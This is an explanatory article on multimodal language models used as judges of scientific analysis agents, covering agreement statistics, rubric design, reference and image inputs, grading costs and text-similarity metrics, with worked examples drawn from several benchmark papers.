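# Multimodal language models as judges of scientific analysis

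## What a multimodal judge is and how its agreement is measured

A multimodal judge is a language model that accepts images as well as text and grades another system's output by following a prompt. In scientific work, that system is usually an analysis agent, which is an AI system that interprets figures, runs code on data, draws plots or does other scientific analysis. Researchers use judges to compare agents and to check whether a change to an agent has improved it. A judge's scores are useful only if they match other evidence of quality, such as expert ratings, so researchers need a way to measure that match.

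*Anagent For Enhancing Scientific Table & Figure Analysis* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a typical case. Its benchmark, AnaBench, contains 63,178 tasks taken from the tables and figures of published papers. An agent receives a figure and a request, and writes a passage of analysis. The original paper's discussion of the figure serves as the reference, meaning the text, image or data that the evaluator takes as correct. Given a plot of signal-to-noise ratios, an agent running on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B described a main peak near 8 decibels and a tail reaching 40 to 60. The passage reads like competent prose from a signal-processing paper, but according to Guo and colleagues, it gets the plot's numbers, shapes and trends wrong.

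GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, graded passages like this one. Its prompt contained the agent's text, the authors' text and a rubric (the written criteria and scale that the judge must apply) with grades of 0, 1 or 2 for accuracy, completeness, format, clarity and faithfulness. The printed prompt has no slot for the figure, so unless the image was sent with it, the judge's only source for what the plot showed was the authors' text.

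Models are used as judges mainly because expert time is scarce. In the same project, three experts in each of six fields rated 600 analyses in total, less than one percent of the benchmark's size. The judge also cost about $45 per 100 analyses, which limited the evaluation to a sample of 300 per agent.

The other reason is that open-ended work has many acceptable forms. *An Evaluation-Centric Paradigm for Scientific Visualization Agents* (2025), a position paper, points out that one dataset can support several equally valid pictures, viewpoints and parameter settings. That makes it hard to write a rule-based metric, a score that a fixed procedure computes without using a model's judgment. Rule-based metrics include similarity metrics, which measure how close an output is to a reference text or image, and executable checks, which run the agent's code or inspect its output data and compare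 the result with a known answer.

An evaluation can combine a model judge with rule-based checks. In the position paper's demonstration, an agent had to render a scanned bonsai with a brown pot, silver branches and golden leaves. GPT-4o compared the agent's picture with a target picture, while scripts reloaded the saved state of the visualization program and confirmed the rendering and colour settings. The scripts made the evaluation more reliable, but someone had to write and maintain them for that one case.

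### Ways of grading

In pointwise scoring, the judge grades one output at a time on a scale, as GPT-4.1-mini did above. In pairwise comparison, it sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. In batch ranking, it ranks several outputs from best to worst.

Pointwise scoring is the most efficient way to compare many systems, because the number of judgments grows in proportion to the number of systems. The number of pairs grows much faster, from 36 for nine systems to 190 for twenty. But pairwise comparison can detect small differences that a coarse scale would hide, and absolute scores are more likely to shift when the judge model changes.

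Any of these modes can work with or without a reference. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested the difference by having GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, and counting how often it accepted a wrong answer as correct. It did so in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt. When it first solved the problem separately and then received its own solution as a reference, it did so in 3 of 20. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems, but the wrong answers in the prompt had misled it. Twenty cases is a very small sample, though a drop this large is unlikely to be chance.

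In open-ended analysis, a reference narrows what counts as right. An agent's observation about a figure may be true even if it doesn't appear in the paper.

### Where the method comes from

The paper by Zheng and colleagues also named the general practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and was the first to test it systematically. The judges were text-only and the task was ordinary chat. Six models answered 80 two-turn questions, and 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of votes, while the humans agreed with each other on 81%.

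That 85% excludes ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. These are the hard cases, and they make up about a third of the votes. With them included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time, and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time. GPT-4 still did as well as another human, which was the paper's main claim, but that is a modest standard when humans disagree with each other on more than a third of the votes.

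Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to images in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*. They collected 4,414 pairs of an image and an instruction from 14 datasets, gathered about 17,000 responses from six models, and rated the responses themselves. They then tested eleven multimodal models as judges in three settings: scoring from 1 to 5, pairwise comparison and batch ranking. GPT-4V, the best of them, reached an average correlation of 0.490 with human scores. In pairwise comparison it matched the human choice 63.6% of the time with ties included and 77.3% with ties excluded. Its rankings had an average normalized edit distance of 0.361 from the human ones, where 0 means an identical order. Gemini's correlation with human scores was only 0.304, mainly because it gave nearly everything about 4 out of 5.

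Chen and colleagues conclude that multimodal judges do well on pairs and poorly on scores and rankings. The headline numbers cannot show this by themselves, since a correlation, an accuracy and an edit distance are not on one scale. A better comparison comes from a follow-up in which annotators looked at GPT-4V's judgments and said whether they agreed. They accepted 79% of its pairwise choices, 70% of its scores and 62% of its rankings. The order is the same, but the gap between pairs and scores looks a good deal smaller. (Accepting a judgment is also easier than arriving at it independently. When labellers in the chat study had disagreed with GPT-4, they still called its judgment reasonable in 75% of cases.)

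Results also varied by subject. In all three settings, GPT-4V did better than its average on charts (correlation 0.645) and worse than its average on a set of science questions (0.383). The human raters were six of the paper's authors, not specialists in each field, so neither correlation measures agreement with scientific experts.

Newer models have since replaced every judge in that study, so its numbers should not be used as estimates for a judge chosen today, but the problem may remain. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compares ratings of text summaries by seven later models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human ratings. Correlations ran from 0.55 to 0.75 for consistency but only from 0.40 to 0.54 for relevance. A judge's agreement with people seems to depend on what it is grading as well as on how new it is.

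### What each agreement statistic ignores

Suppose an expert scores four outputs 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, and a judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The judge ranks the outputs in the same order as the expert but scores each one a point lower. The measured agreement therefore depends on the statistic, from perfect by rank correlation to zero by exact match.

| Statistic | Value in this example | What it ignores |
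|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | A constant offset, or a stretched or squeezed scale |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | Everything except rank order |
| Kendall's tau | 1.00 | The size of the gap in a misordered pair |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | How far apart two unequal scores lie |
| Krippendorff's alpha (interval scale) | 0.71 | Which rater is the odd one out |
| Intraclass correlation (absolute agreement) | 0.77 | Whether the judge is harsh or lenient |
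| Intraclass correlation (consistency) | 1.00 | A constant offset |
| Mean absolute error | 1.00 point | The direction of errors, and agreement by luck |

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the two graders order the same way minus the share that they order differently. All three range from −1 to 1, and none of them shows whether a judge is uniformly harsh. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on estimating judge reliability, accordingly lists Pearson as a measure of correlation, not agreement.

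This offset occurs in practice. Guo and colleagues report average grades from the judge and from experts for two systems on five criteria. The correlation across these ten pairs of averages works out to above 0.99, yet the judge's average is lower than the experts' in every pair, by a mean of 3.9 percentage points. The correlation is so high mostly because both the judge and the experts gave low grades for completeness and high grades for format.

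Two text judges in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) show the same pattern on individual items. Scores from DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash correlate at 0.895 over 595 items, but DeepSeek's are 0.122 lower on average. This gap is larger than its item-to-item standard deviation of 0.090. Applying the same pass mark to both judges would give quite different pass rates.

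Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters give the same label, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a judge and an expert each pass or fail the same 100 outputs. Both pass 45, both fail 35, the judge alone passes 15, and the expert alone passes 5. Their raw agreement is (45 + 35) / 100 = 0.80.

Some of this agreement could arise by chance. The judge passes 60% of outputs and the expert passes 50%. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass an output 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% of the time and both would fail it 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa divides the actual improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement: (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. An evaluator should report the pass rates alongside kappa, because kappa alone doesn't show that the judge is more lenient than the expert.

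Kappa can also mislead when nearly every output gets the same label. If the judge and the expert each pass 95 of 100 outputs but never fail the same one, they agree on 90, yet kappa is slightly below zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the corrected statistics for this reason. Both numbers are correct, but the outputs contain too few failures to show whether the judge can recognize one.

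The choice between correlation and kappa can change which judges pass an evaluation. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on text and found that 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 of those 36 also passed a second test, which compared each judge's kappa with the kappa between human annotators.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike plain kappa, it lets the evaluator choose how to measure the distance between scores. On an interval scale the usual choice is the squared difference, so scores of 0 and 2 count as four times the disagreement of scores of 0 and 1. Weighted kappa can do something similar for two raters. Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of how consistently judges repeat their own scores, prefers it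 for those reasons.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between outputs, rather than from differences between raters or noise. It has several versions, and papers do not always make clear which one they used. The absolute-agreement version, unlike the consistency version, penalizes a constant offset between raters. Some versions describe a single rater, while others describe the average of a whole panel, which is normally more reliable than any one member. All versions fall when the outputs are similar in quality, even if the raters are just as careful.

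Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the expert's. It is the easiest statistic to interpret because it is in the same units as the scores, but it can make a useless judge look accurate. If experts give 70% of outputs a 1 on a scale from 0 to 2, a judge that always answers 1 has an error of only 0.3.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) recommends that studies with two fixed raters use Cohen's kappa for unordered labels, weighted kappa or alpha for an ordered rubric, and the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation for continuous scores. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 report no chance-corrected statistic. The sample was hand-picked to cover known kinds of failure, so this proportion is not an estimate for the whole field.

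Caban also rightly objects to calling any kappa above 0.61 "substantial", a label that comes from behavioural research with human raters. Caban instead suggests a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 where a score decides whether a system is deployed. But any fixed threshold has the same weakness. The uniformly harsh judge in the table, for example, has an alpha above 0.67 even though it never gives the same score as the expert.

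### Whole systems and single outputs

All of these statistics can apply at two levels. Instance-level agreement is how similarly two graders score the same individual outputs, and system-level agreement is how similarly they rank systems by average score. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) defines both for judges that count errors in generated text. For the instance level, it correlates the two judges' counts over every output of every system. For the system level, it averages each judge's counts within each system and correlates the averages, so fourteen systems yield fourteen pairs of numbers.

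System-level agreement can be high even when instance-level agreement is poor, because averaging cancels random errors. Suppose a judge's errors on single outputs have a standard deviation of 1 point, and each system produces 400 outputs. The error in a system's average then has a standard deviation of 1/√400, or 0.05 points. The judge will almost always correctly rank two systems that are truly 0.3 points apart, even though its score for a single output is typically off by more than half a point.

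Averaging cancels out a judge's errors only if they have no pattern. If a judge favours long answers, or models from its own developer, it consistently scores the favoured system too high, and averaging over more outputs doesn't remove that bias.

Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. In the chat study by Zheng and colleagues, agreement between GPT-4 and humans rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between the two models being compared widened. Adding a few very weak systems to a benchmark will therefore raise the judge's agreement with humans, even though the judge is no better at telling the good systems apart.

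System-level results also rest on very few data points. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five judges rank nine systems and compared the rankings with human votes. Two judges reached a tau of 0.889, two reached 0.667 and one reached 0.167. Out of 36 pairs of systems, this means 2, 6 and 15 pairs respectively were ordered differently from the human ranking. The paper also simulated judges with the same rates of ties and of agreement on individual verdicts, but with their disagreements placed at random. Every observed tau, including the 0.167, fell within the simulated range, so tau over nine systems could not distinguish a judge with a systematic preference from a noisy one.

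The comparison by Guo and colleagues provides even less evidence at this level. The judge gave their baseline 54% and their improved agent 63%, while experts gave them 57% and 68%. The judge ranked the two systems in the same order as the experts, but random guessing would do so half the time. Guo and colleagues also report an alpha of 0.89 from their expert study, which measures how well the experts agreed with one another, not how well the judge agreed with them.

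The level that matters depends on how the judge is used. Someone choosing between two agents needs their average scores to be in the right order. Someone discarding bad analyses one by one, or sending an agent feedback on a particular figure, needs the individual scores to be right, and a good system-level correlation is no evidence that they are.

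## Writing the rubric and choosing what the judge sees

To set up a judge, an evaluator first decides which properties of an output a fixed rule can check. The remaining properties become the rubric's criteria, each with a scale and a definition of every grade. The evaluator then chooses what to show the judge, sets the format of its answer, and decides how to turn the grades into a score.

Guo and colleagues apply one general rubric to written analyses of any table or figure in AnaBench. *SciVisAgentBench* (Ai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses separate criteria that experts wrote for each of its 108 visualization tasks, such as rendering a medical scan or drawing the flow lines of a tornado.

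### What a rule can settle

A rule gives the same answer every time and takes almost no compute, so rules should handle every property they can measure properly, instead of a judge. For example, one agent that Guo and colleagues tested filled its answer with the string "The 90" over and over, which a script that counts repeated phrases would catch. In tests by Ai and colleagues, OpenAI's coding agent Codex captured the whole window of an imaging program instead of the picture inside it, which a check on the image's dimensions might have caught.

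Ai and colleagues score a good part of their benchmark with rules. Scripts check whether the agent's code ran and produced an image, and compare multiple-choice answers with the correct ones. If a task asks for the coordinates of special points in a dataset, a script pairs the agent's points with the true ones and measures how well they match. Other scripts can check the visualization program's saved settings, as in the bonsai demonstration. One group of tasks, on the topology of data, uses no model judge.

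A rule is useful only if it measures the right thing. Ai and colleagues also used CodeBERT, a language model for code, to score how similar each agent's script was to a reference script. Working and broken scripts often got similar scores, so the team left this measure out of the final results.

AnaBench could use rules for more of its checks. Format is one of the judge's five criteria, but a script could check much of it, including whether a LaTeX passage compiles and whether a cross-reference points to an existing label. Guo and colleagues already check format and length by rule when they train their agent, which earns the length part of its reward only if its analysis is between half and one and a half times as long as the reference. For tables, a script could also look up each quoted number in the LaTeX or XML source. An image of a plot has no such source, so checking the values that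 an agent read from it requires a judge, an expert or the original data.

### Turning the rest into criteria

Rubric criteria should come from errors that agents make. Guo and colleagues examined 120 analyses by Qwen3-VL-8B and found seven kinds of error: misreading the image or layout, inventing content, misunderstanding the field's terms, losing track of a long context, and getting the breadth, depth or objective of the analysis wrong. Their rubric has five criteria.

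| Criterion | What the judge assesses | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content accuracy | Whether the text correctly reflects the values, trends and findings shown | Mostly inaccurate | Partially accurate | Fully accurate |
| Analytical completeness | Whether it develops the interpretations and conclusions that the data imply | Most key analyses missing | Some missing | All present |
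| Format correctness | Whether structure, typing or formatting breaks the task's requirements | Many errors | Some errors | No errors |
| Clarity and coherence | Whether the writing is clear, well organized and logical | Poorly written | Moderately clear | Clear and coherent |
| Reliability and faithfulness | Whether it contains claims that the reference does not support | Mostly hallucinated | Partially hallucinated | Fully reasonable |

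The criteria overlap more than their names suggest. Guo and colleagues give an example of a failed analysis, which describes two tables of unfinished runs for several methods from game theory. Its percentages all match the first table, but it ignores the second and concludes that one method, the Shapley value, needs significantly more computation than the others. The first table hardly supports this, since the rate of unfinished runs is nearly the same for the Banzhaf value (1.89%) as for the Shapley value (1.93%), and in the second table the Banzhaf value's rate is higher.

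This analysis gets its numbers right, which suggests a 2 for accuracy. But the accuracy criterion also rules out any "omission", so the missing table could lower the accuracy grade as well as the completeness grade. The bad inference could count against accuracy, completeness or faithfulness. Two careful judges could easily disagree. The criteria would overlap less if accuracy covered only what the analysis says about the data, completeness only what it leaves out, and faithfulness only conclusions that go beyond the evidence.

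Evidence from outside science also supports grading how well a model reads an image separately from what it does next. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models answer dangerous requests that combine a picture with a short text. Human raters graded image recognition separately from the safety of the response. The models clearly misread the picture in 38 responses, of which 25 were safe but useless, 9 were unsafe, and 4 were both safe and useful. For example, one model mistook a 10,000-yen note for a nonexistent 100,000-yen note but still correctly warned that counterfeiting is a crime. An agent can also misread a value in a plot but get the trend right, and a single grade would hide the error.

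Ai and colleagues avoid much of the ambiguity by making the criteria specific to each task. In a sample of 21 tasks, experts had written 65 criteria, or about three per task. The model judges agreed with experts best on explicit, visible properties, such as whether a structure had the right colour or opacity, and less well on overall visual quality. However, experts need time to write specific criteria, which is manageable for 108 tasks but impractical for the 63,178 in AnaBench.

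An evaluator with a few hundred tasks could keep the general criteria but have an expert list the key findings for each task in advance. The judge then marks each finding as present or absent, so completeness becomes a count and a reader can see which findings the agent missed.

### Keeping the labels the same as the prompt

The main text of Guo and colleagues' paper and its table of expert ratings call the five dimensions analysis consistency, query-analysis alignment, knowledge utilization, format correctness and grounding accuracy. Of these names, only format correctness also appears in the prompt.

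The names in the two lists suggest different measurements. Format comes third in the prompt and fourth in the other list. If the lists otherwise follow the same order, "query-analysis alignment" is the completeness grade and "knowledge utilization" is the grade for clarity and coherence. The judge gave an unimproved Qwen3-VL-4B agent 67.63% for "knowledge utilization". A reader would conclude that the agent makes decent use of background knowledge, when the judge may only have found its writing fairly clear.

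The other names would not fit the printed prompt anyway, because it has slots only for the type of data, the reference and the agent's text. Without the query and the background material, the judge cannot grade how well an analysis fits the query or how well the agent used the material. The format criterion has the same problem, since it refers to task requirements that the prompt does not contain. A results table should therefore repeat the prompt's labels word for word. It should also name the judge model that produced each score, because the main text lists Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini as judges, while the detailed results come from GPT-4.1-mini alone.

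In this study, the improved agent has a "critic" component that reviews each draft against the judge's five criteria, while the baseline has no critic. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from tailoring drafts to the rubric, even if the analyses also became better. An evaluator can test for this by giving the baseline the rubric too, or by keeping a few criteria out of the agent's prompts.

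### Coarse and fine scales

A scale from 0 to 2 is easy to describe and apply, but its middle grade covers a wide range of quality. If a figure supports five key findings, an analysis that includes three and one that includes four are both missing "some" findings, so both get a 1 for completeness. An agent that improves from three findings to four gets the same score on that figure.

This matters less for comparing systems than for giving feedback on a single analysis. Over hundreds of figures, some outputs will cross a boundary between grades, so a system's average score still changes. But someone who receives a 1 learns very little about what to fix.

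Ai and colleagues had the judge score each criterion from 0 to 10. A scale this fine helps only if the judge uses it consistently, so they repeated each judgment five times and also varied the wording of the criteria, the description of the scale, the order of the images and whether the judge could see the reference image. The standard deviation of a task's score averaged 0.27 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.44 for GPT-5.2 and 0.78 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Gemini as the judge, a one-point difference between two single outputs could easily be noise.

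Ai and colleagues convert these numbers into a "stability score" by dividing the standard deviation by 11, averaging over tasks, and subtracting the result from 1. This formula penalizes instability only lightly. A judge that flipped at random between 0 and 10 would still score around 0.5, so the resulting scores of 0.975, 0.960 and 0.929 are less impressive than they look. The deviations in points are easier to interpret, but they pool every variation, so they cannot show whether, for example, hiding the reference mattered more than rewording the criteria.

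The description attached to each grade, called an anchor, probably matters as much as the number of grades. "Partially accurate" leaves the judge to decide how many errors are too many. An anchor such as "one value or trend is wrong, but the main finding holds" leaves less room for disagreement.

Noe and colleagues grade responses on a five-point scale. Grades 1 and 2 are for unsafe responses, 3 is for safe but uninformative responses, and 4 and 5 are for responses that are both safe and useful. One scale can measure both safety and usefulness because usefulness only matters once a response is safe. The scale also lets them report the percentage of responses graded 1 or 2 and the percentage graded 4 or 5. A rubric for scientific analysis could use a middle grade in the same way, to separate a vague passage that contains no errors from one that explains the figure.

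### Giving the judge the image and a reference

It is unclear whether the judge in AnaBench saw the figures. The prompt has no slot for a figure, but software often attaches images separately from the text. The prompt opens by telling the judge that it has a table or figure as well as the reference analysis, yet the instructions that follow ask it only to compare the reference with the analysis being judged.

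Only a judge that sees the figure can check values the authors did not discuss, so an accuracy grade means something different when the judge does not see it. Evaluators should therefore save at least one complete request, including attachments, and report which images it contained and at what resolution.

Noe and colleagues measured how much the image helps a judge, though for safety rather than science. They had Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o grade 400 Japanese responses, with and without the image and with and without a human-written reference answer. They then checked how well each judge identified the responses that human raters had called unsafe. Recall is the share of those unsafe responses that the judge flagged, and precision is the share of flagged responses that the raters had also called unsafe. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for the safe and unsafe classes into one number.

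| Judge | Image | Reference | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | No | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | Yes | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | No | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | Yes | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | No | No | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | No | Yes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
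| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

In Noe and colleagues' four comparisons, the image raised macro F1 by a modest 0.03 to 0.06 in three and made no difference in the fourth, where GPT-4o already had a reference. They conclude, however, that the image helped in every setting.

The reference had a larger effect on recall. Among judges that saw the image, it raised Gemini's recall from 0.32 to 0.48 and GPT-4o's from 0.34 to 0.70. Gemini's precision barely fell, from 0.58 to 0.56, but GPT-4o's fell from 0.45 to 0.30. For every 100 unsafe responses, the reference increased the number GPT-4o caught from 34 to 70 and its false alarms from about 40 to about 160. That may be a good trade if a person reviews everything the judge flags, but it's a bad one if the judge's verdict is final.

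The false alarms occurred because GPT-4o, when given a detailed reference in the prompt, marked down safe but very short answers, such as a plain "no", for not resembling the reference. Gemini did not do this. Even with a reference, both judges agreed with the human raters less than two human raters agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.45 to 0.55, against 0.68).

A reference can also partly replace the image. For Gemini, a reference without the image worked slightly better than the image without a reference, probably because many reference answers reveal what the picture shows. If the reference explains that printing banknotes is a crime, the judge can guess that the picture shows a banknote. The same could happen in AnaBench, where the authors' discussion of a figure usually mentions its main features, so a judge could seem competent without seeing the figure.

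### When the reference is only one good answer

A reference is safest when the task has only one correct result, so Ai and colleagues designed their benchmark around such tasks. For each task, experts specify the rendering method, viewpoint, colours and, where relevant, lighting. Other researchers then carry out the task. If they find several reasonable but clearly different results, the team either adds constraints or drops the task. As a result, the benchmark doesn't cover open-ended exploration, which is a large part of real scientific visualization.

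AnaBench takes its references from what researchers wrote about the figures in their own papers. The researchers were not trying to describe each figure completely, and they also drew on other sections of the paper and on other papers. An agent may therefore miss a point that it could not have learned from the figure. The prompt allows reasonable inferences, but only if the reference covers them in some way, so the judge could count a correct observation as a hallucination because the reference doesn't include it.

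Using different evidence for different criteria would work better. The judge can check accuracy and faithfulness against the figure and its caption, and use the reference analysis only to check completeness. The prompt should also state that the reference is one acceptable analysis and that extra correct points should not lower the grade.

In the visualization benchmark, the judge receives the reference image, the agent's image and the criteria. Where necessary, the software first re-renders the agent's result with a standard viewpoint and background, so that the judge doesn't penalize irrelevant differences. The human experts in the validation study received the same information as the judge. This is worth copying, because if experts see a figure that the judge doesn't, they could disagree with the judge because of the inputs rather than the judge's ability.

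### Code and execution logs

An agent that analyses data also leaves code and a log of what it ran. Ai and colleagues record these logs but do not grade them, because several sequences of actions can produce the same picture and nobody has a reliable list of the correct ones. Grading only the result also lets them compare agents that write scripts with agents that operate the software in other ways.

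The case for including the log is stronger when the agent reports numbers. If a report gives a correlation of 0.62, the log may show whether the agent calculated it, but the prose and the plot will not. However, logs are long and often contain the agent's comments about how well the work went, which could influence the judge. A sensible compromise is to grade the figure and text without the log, then use a separate call with the log to check whether each reported number has a source. Rerunning the code is better still, if the evaluator can do it.

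### One call or several

Guo and colleagues ask for all five grades in one call. The judge must first write out its reasoning and then give each grade inside its own labelled tag, so a script can easily extract the grades. Because a language model generates text in order, reasoning that comes first can influence the grades rather than only justify them afterwards. The written reasoning also gives people a record to check, although the stated reasons may not be the real cause of a grade.

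Grading all five criteria in one call is cheap because the analysis is sent only once, but the judge's assessment of one criterion can affect its grades on the others, so that a badly inaccurate analysis also gets a low grade for clarity. Separate calls prevent a grade on one criterion from directly influencing the next, but the evaluator pays to send the same material five times. Ai and colleagues give the judge a set of criteria together and shuffle their order between trials.

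Neither study compares one call with several, so an evaluator needs a pilot to choose between them, for example by grading 50 outputs both ways. If the grades for different criteria are much more strongly correlated in the single call, spillover is a likely reason, and separate calls may be worth the money.

The instructions also have to match the answer format. The AnaBench prompt includes an instruction to rate overall quality from 0 to 2, but the answer format has no place for an overall grade. This probably did little harm, but a trial run should catch leftover instructions like this. The evaluator should also decide beforehand how to handle a grade that is missing or off the scale. It is reasonable to repeat the call once and, if that fails, record a missing value, because a zero would penalize the agent for the judge's mistake.

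### From grades to a percentage

Guo and colleagues report percentages without explaining the conversion, but judging from the scores, each must be the share of possible points a system earned. Each system has 300 graded analyses, worth up to 2 points each on a criterion, for a maximum of 600. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy score of 52.83% corresponds to 317 points out of 600, and the other scores fit the same pattern.

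| Criterion | Points out of 600 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Content accuracy | 317 | 52.83 |
| Analytical completeness | 187 | 31.17 |
| Format correctness | 445 | 74.17 |
| Clarity and coherence | 417 | 69.50 |
| Reliability and faithfulness | 367 | 61.17 |
| Average | 346.6 | 57.77 |

An accuracy of 52.83% means that the agent earned 317 of 600 possible points, not that 52.83% of its analyses were accurate. The agent could have earned those points with 17 fully accurate analyses (2 points each) and 283 partially accurate ones (1 point each), or with 158 fully accurate analyses, 1 partially accurate one and 141 that were mostly wrong (0 points). Most scientists would find the first agent mediocre and the second one dangerous, so the number of 0s, 1s and 2s should appear next to the percentage.

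The average also weights every criterion equally, so format and clarity, the agent's two best results, make up 40% of it. Without them, the average falls from 57.77% to 48.39%. In an extreme case, an analysis that is mostly wrong about the figure could get 0 for accuracy, 1 each for completeness and faithfulness, and 2 each for format and clarity. It would score 60%, which is higher than Qwen3-VL-8B's average.

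For scientific work, an analysis that gets a 0 for accuracy should probably fail regardless of its other grades. The evaluator would report the share of analyses that pass alongside the grades for each criterion. Any such rule is a judgment about what matters, so the evaluator should choose it before seeing which system it favours.

Missing outputs need a rule too. For their image-similarity measures, Ai and colleagues adjust each average by the share of tasks the agent completed. Otherwise, an agent could raise its average by not completing the hard tasks.

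### What the judging costs

Guo and colleagues report judge scores for 300 analyses from each of 20 systems. These 6,000 judgments come to about $2,700, at about $45 per 100. Judging all 7,319 tasks in their test set would have cost about $3,300 per system, or $66,000 for all 20.

Forty-five cents per analysis is expensive for a single call to a small model with two passages of text. The figure may include images, repeated calls or other expenses that the paper does not itemize, so an evaluator should measure the cost of a few dozen judgments before setting a budget. If the full price applied to every call, grading the five criteria separately would cost $13,500 in total.

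The sample size limits how small a difference the evaluation can detect. With 300 analyses, the standard error of a score on one criterion can be as large as 2.9 percentage points. The version of the agent without extra training beat the plain Qwen3-VL-8B by only 1.3 points on accuracy, less than half that amount. Halving the standard error would take four times as many analyses and raise the bill to about $10,800. Using the same 300 tasks for every system is a cheaper way to make comparisons more precise, because a hard figure then lowers every system's score.

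## Comparing judge scores with text and image similarity metrics

Guo and colleagues had the judge grade only 300 analyses from each system, but six similarity metrics were practical to run on all 7,319 test items. They report that the judge and the metrics show consistent trends, and that this supports using both. An evaluator could use the metrics for most comparisons and save the judge for a few, but only if the agreement is real and the metrics respond to the same qualities as the judge.

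### How the text metrics work

All six metrics compare the agent's analysis with the authors' text.

**ROUGE-L** finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. Guo and colleagues divide its length by the length of the longer text:

ROUGE-L = (length of longest common subsequence) / (length of longer text)

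Most papers instead use the harmonic mean of precision (the subsequence's length divided by the output's) and recall (the subsequence's length divided by the reference's). AnaBench divides by the length of the longer text, which gives the lower of the two. For example, if a 100-word analysis and a 200-word reference share a 50-word subsequence, the usual formula gives 0.33 and AnaBench's gives 0.25. ROUGE-L scores from AnaBench are therefore not comparable with those from most other papers.

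This version also limits the scores of short answers, since an analysis half as long as its reference cannot score above 0.5, even if every word matches. GPT-4.1-mini consistently wrote short analyses when the prompt did not request a length, while the authors' texts varied widely in length, so the model probably lost some points because of length.

**BLEU** counts matching phrases. If p₁ is the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, p₂ the share of its two-word phrases, and so on up to four words, then:

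BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference. In that case it equals exp(1 − r/c), where r is the reference's length and c is the output's. An output half as long as the reference keeps 37% of its score.

**Word overlap** is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. It ignores word order and repetition.

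**METEOR** matches single words and accepts synonyms and paraphrases. It takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall, then lowers the score if the matched words are split into many separate runs.

**Cosine similarity** compares two texts by using a model to turn each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, a·b / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when they point the same way.

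**SciBERT matching** applies a general method called BERTScore using SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers. SciBERT produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) in both texts. Precision is the average similarity between each output token and its closest match in the reference. Recall is the same calculation starting from the reference tokens, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two.

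Guo and colleagues average ROUGE-L, BLEU and word overlap into a lexical score, and the other three metrics into a semantic score. Their rule average is the mean of all six.

### Wrong answers in the right words

Suppose a paper contains the sentence "accuracy rises as depth increases". One agent falsely writes "accuracy falls as depth increases", and another correctly writes "deeper networks are more accurate".

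| Metric | False sentence | True sentence |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.80 | 0 |
| Word overlap | 0.67 | 0 |
| BLEU, phrases of up to two words | 0.63 | 0 |
| BLEU, phrases of up to four words | 0 | 0 |
| METEOR (original penalty) | 0.75 | 0 or close to it |

The false sentence shares four of the reference's five words, in the same order, while the true sentence shares none. BLEU with four-word phrases scores both sentences zero, but the false one gets zero only because its changed word breaks up every four-word phrase. This is less likely to matter in a full paragraph.

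In a longer text, the error barely lowers the score. If a 200-word analysis matches its reference except for "falls" in place of "rises", ROUGE-L is 0.995. Swapping the names of two methods can be just as hard to detect. "Model A beats model B" and "model B beats model A" report opposite results but have a word overlap of exactly 1.

Vector-based metrics score the true paraphrase more fairly, since "deeper" and "depth" have related meanings. They help less with the false sentence, because "rises" and "falls" occur in similar contexts and a language model therefore tends to give them similar vectors. The other four words also still match.

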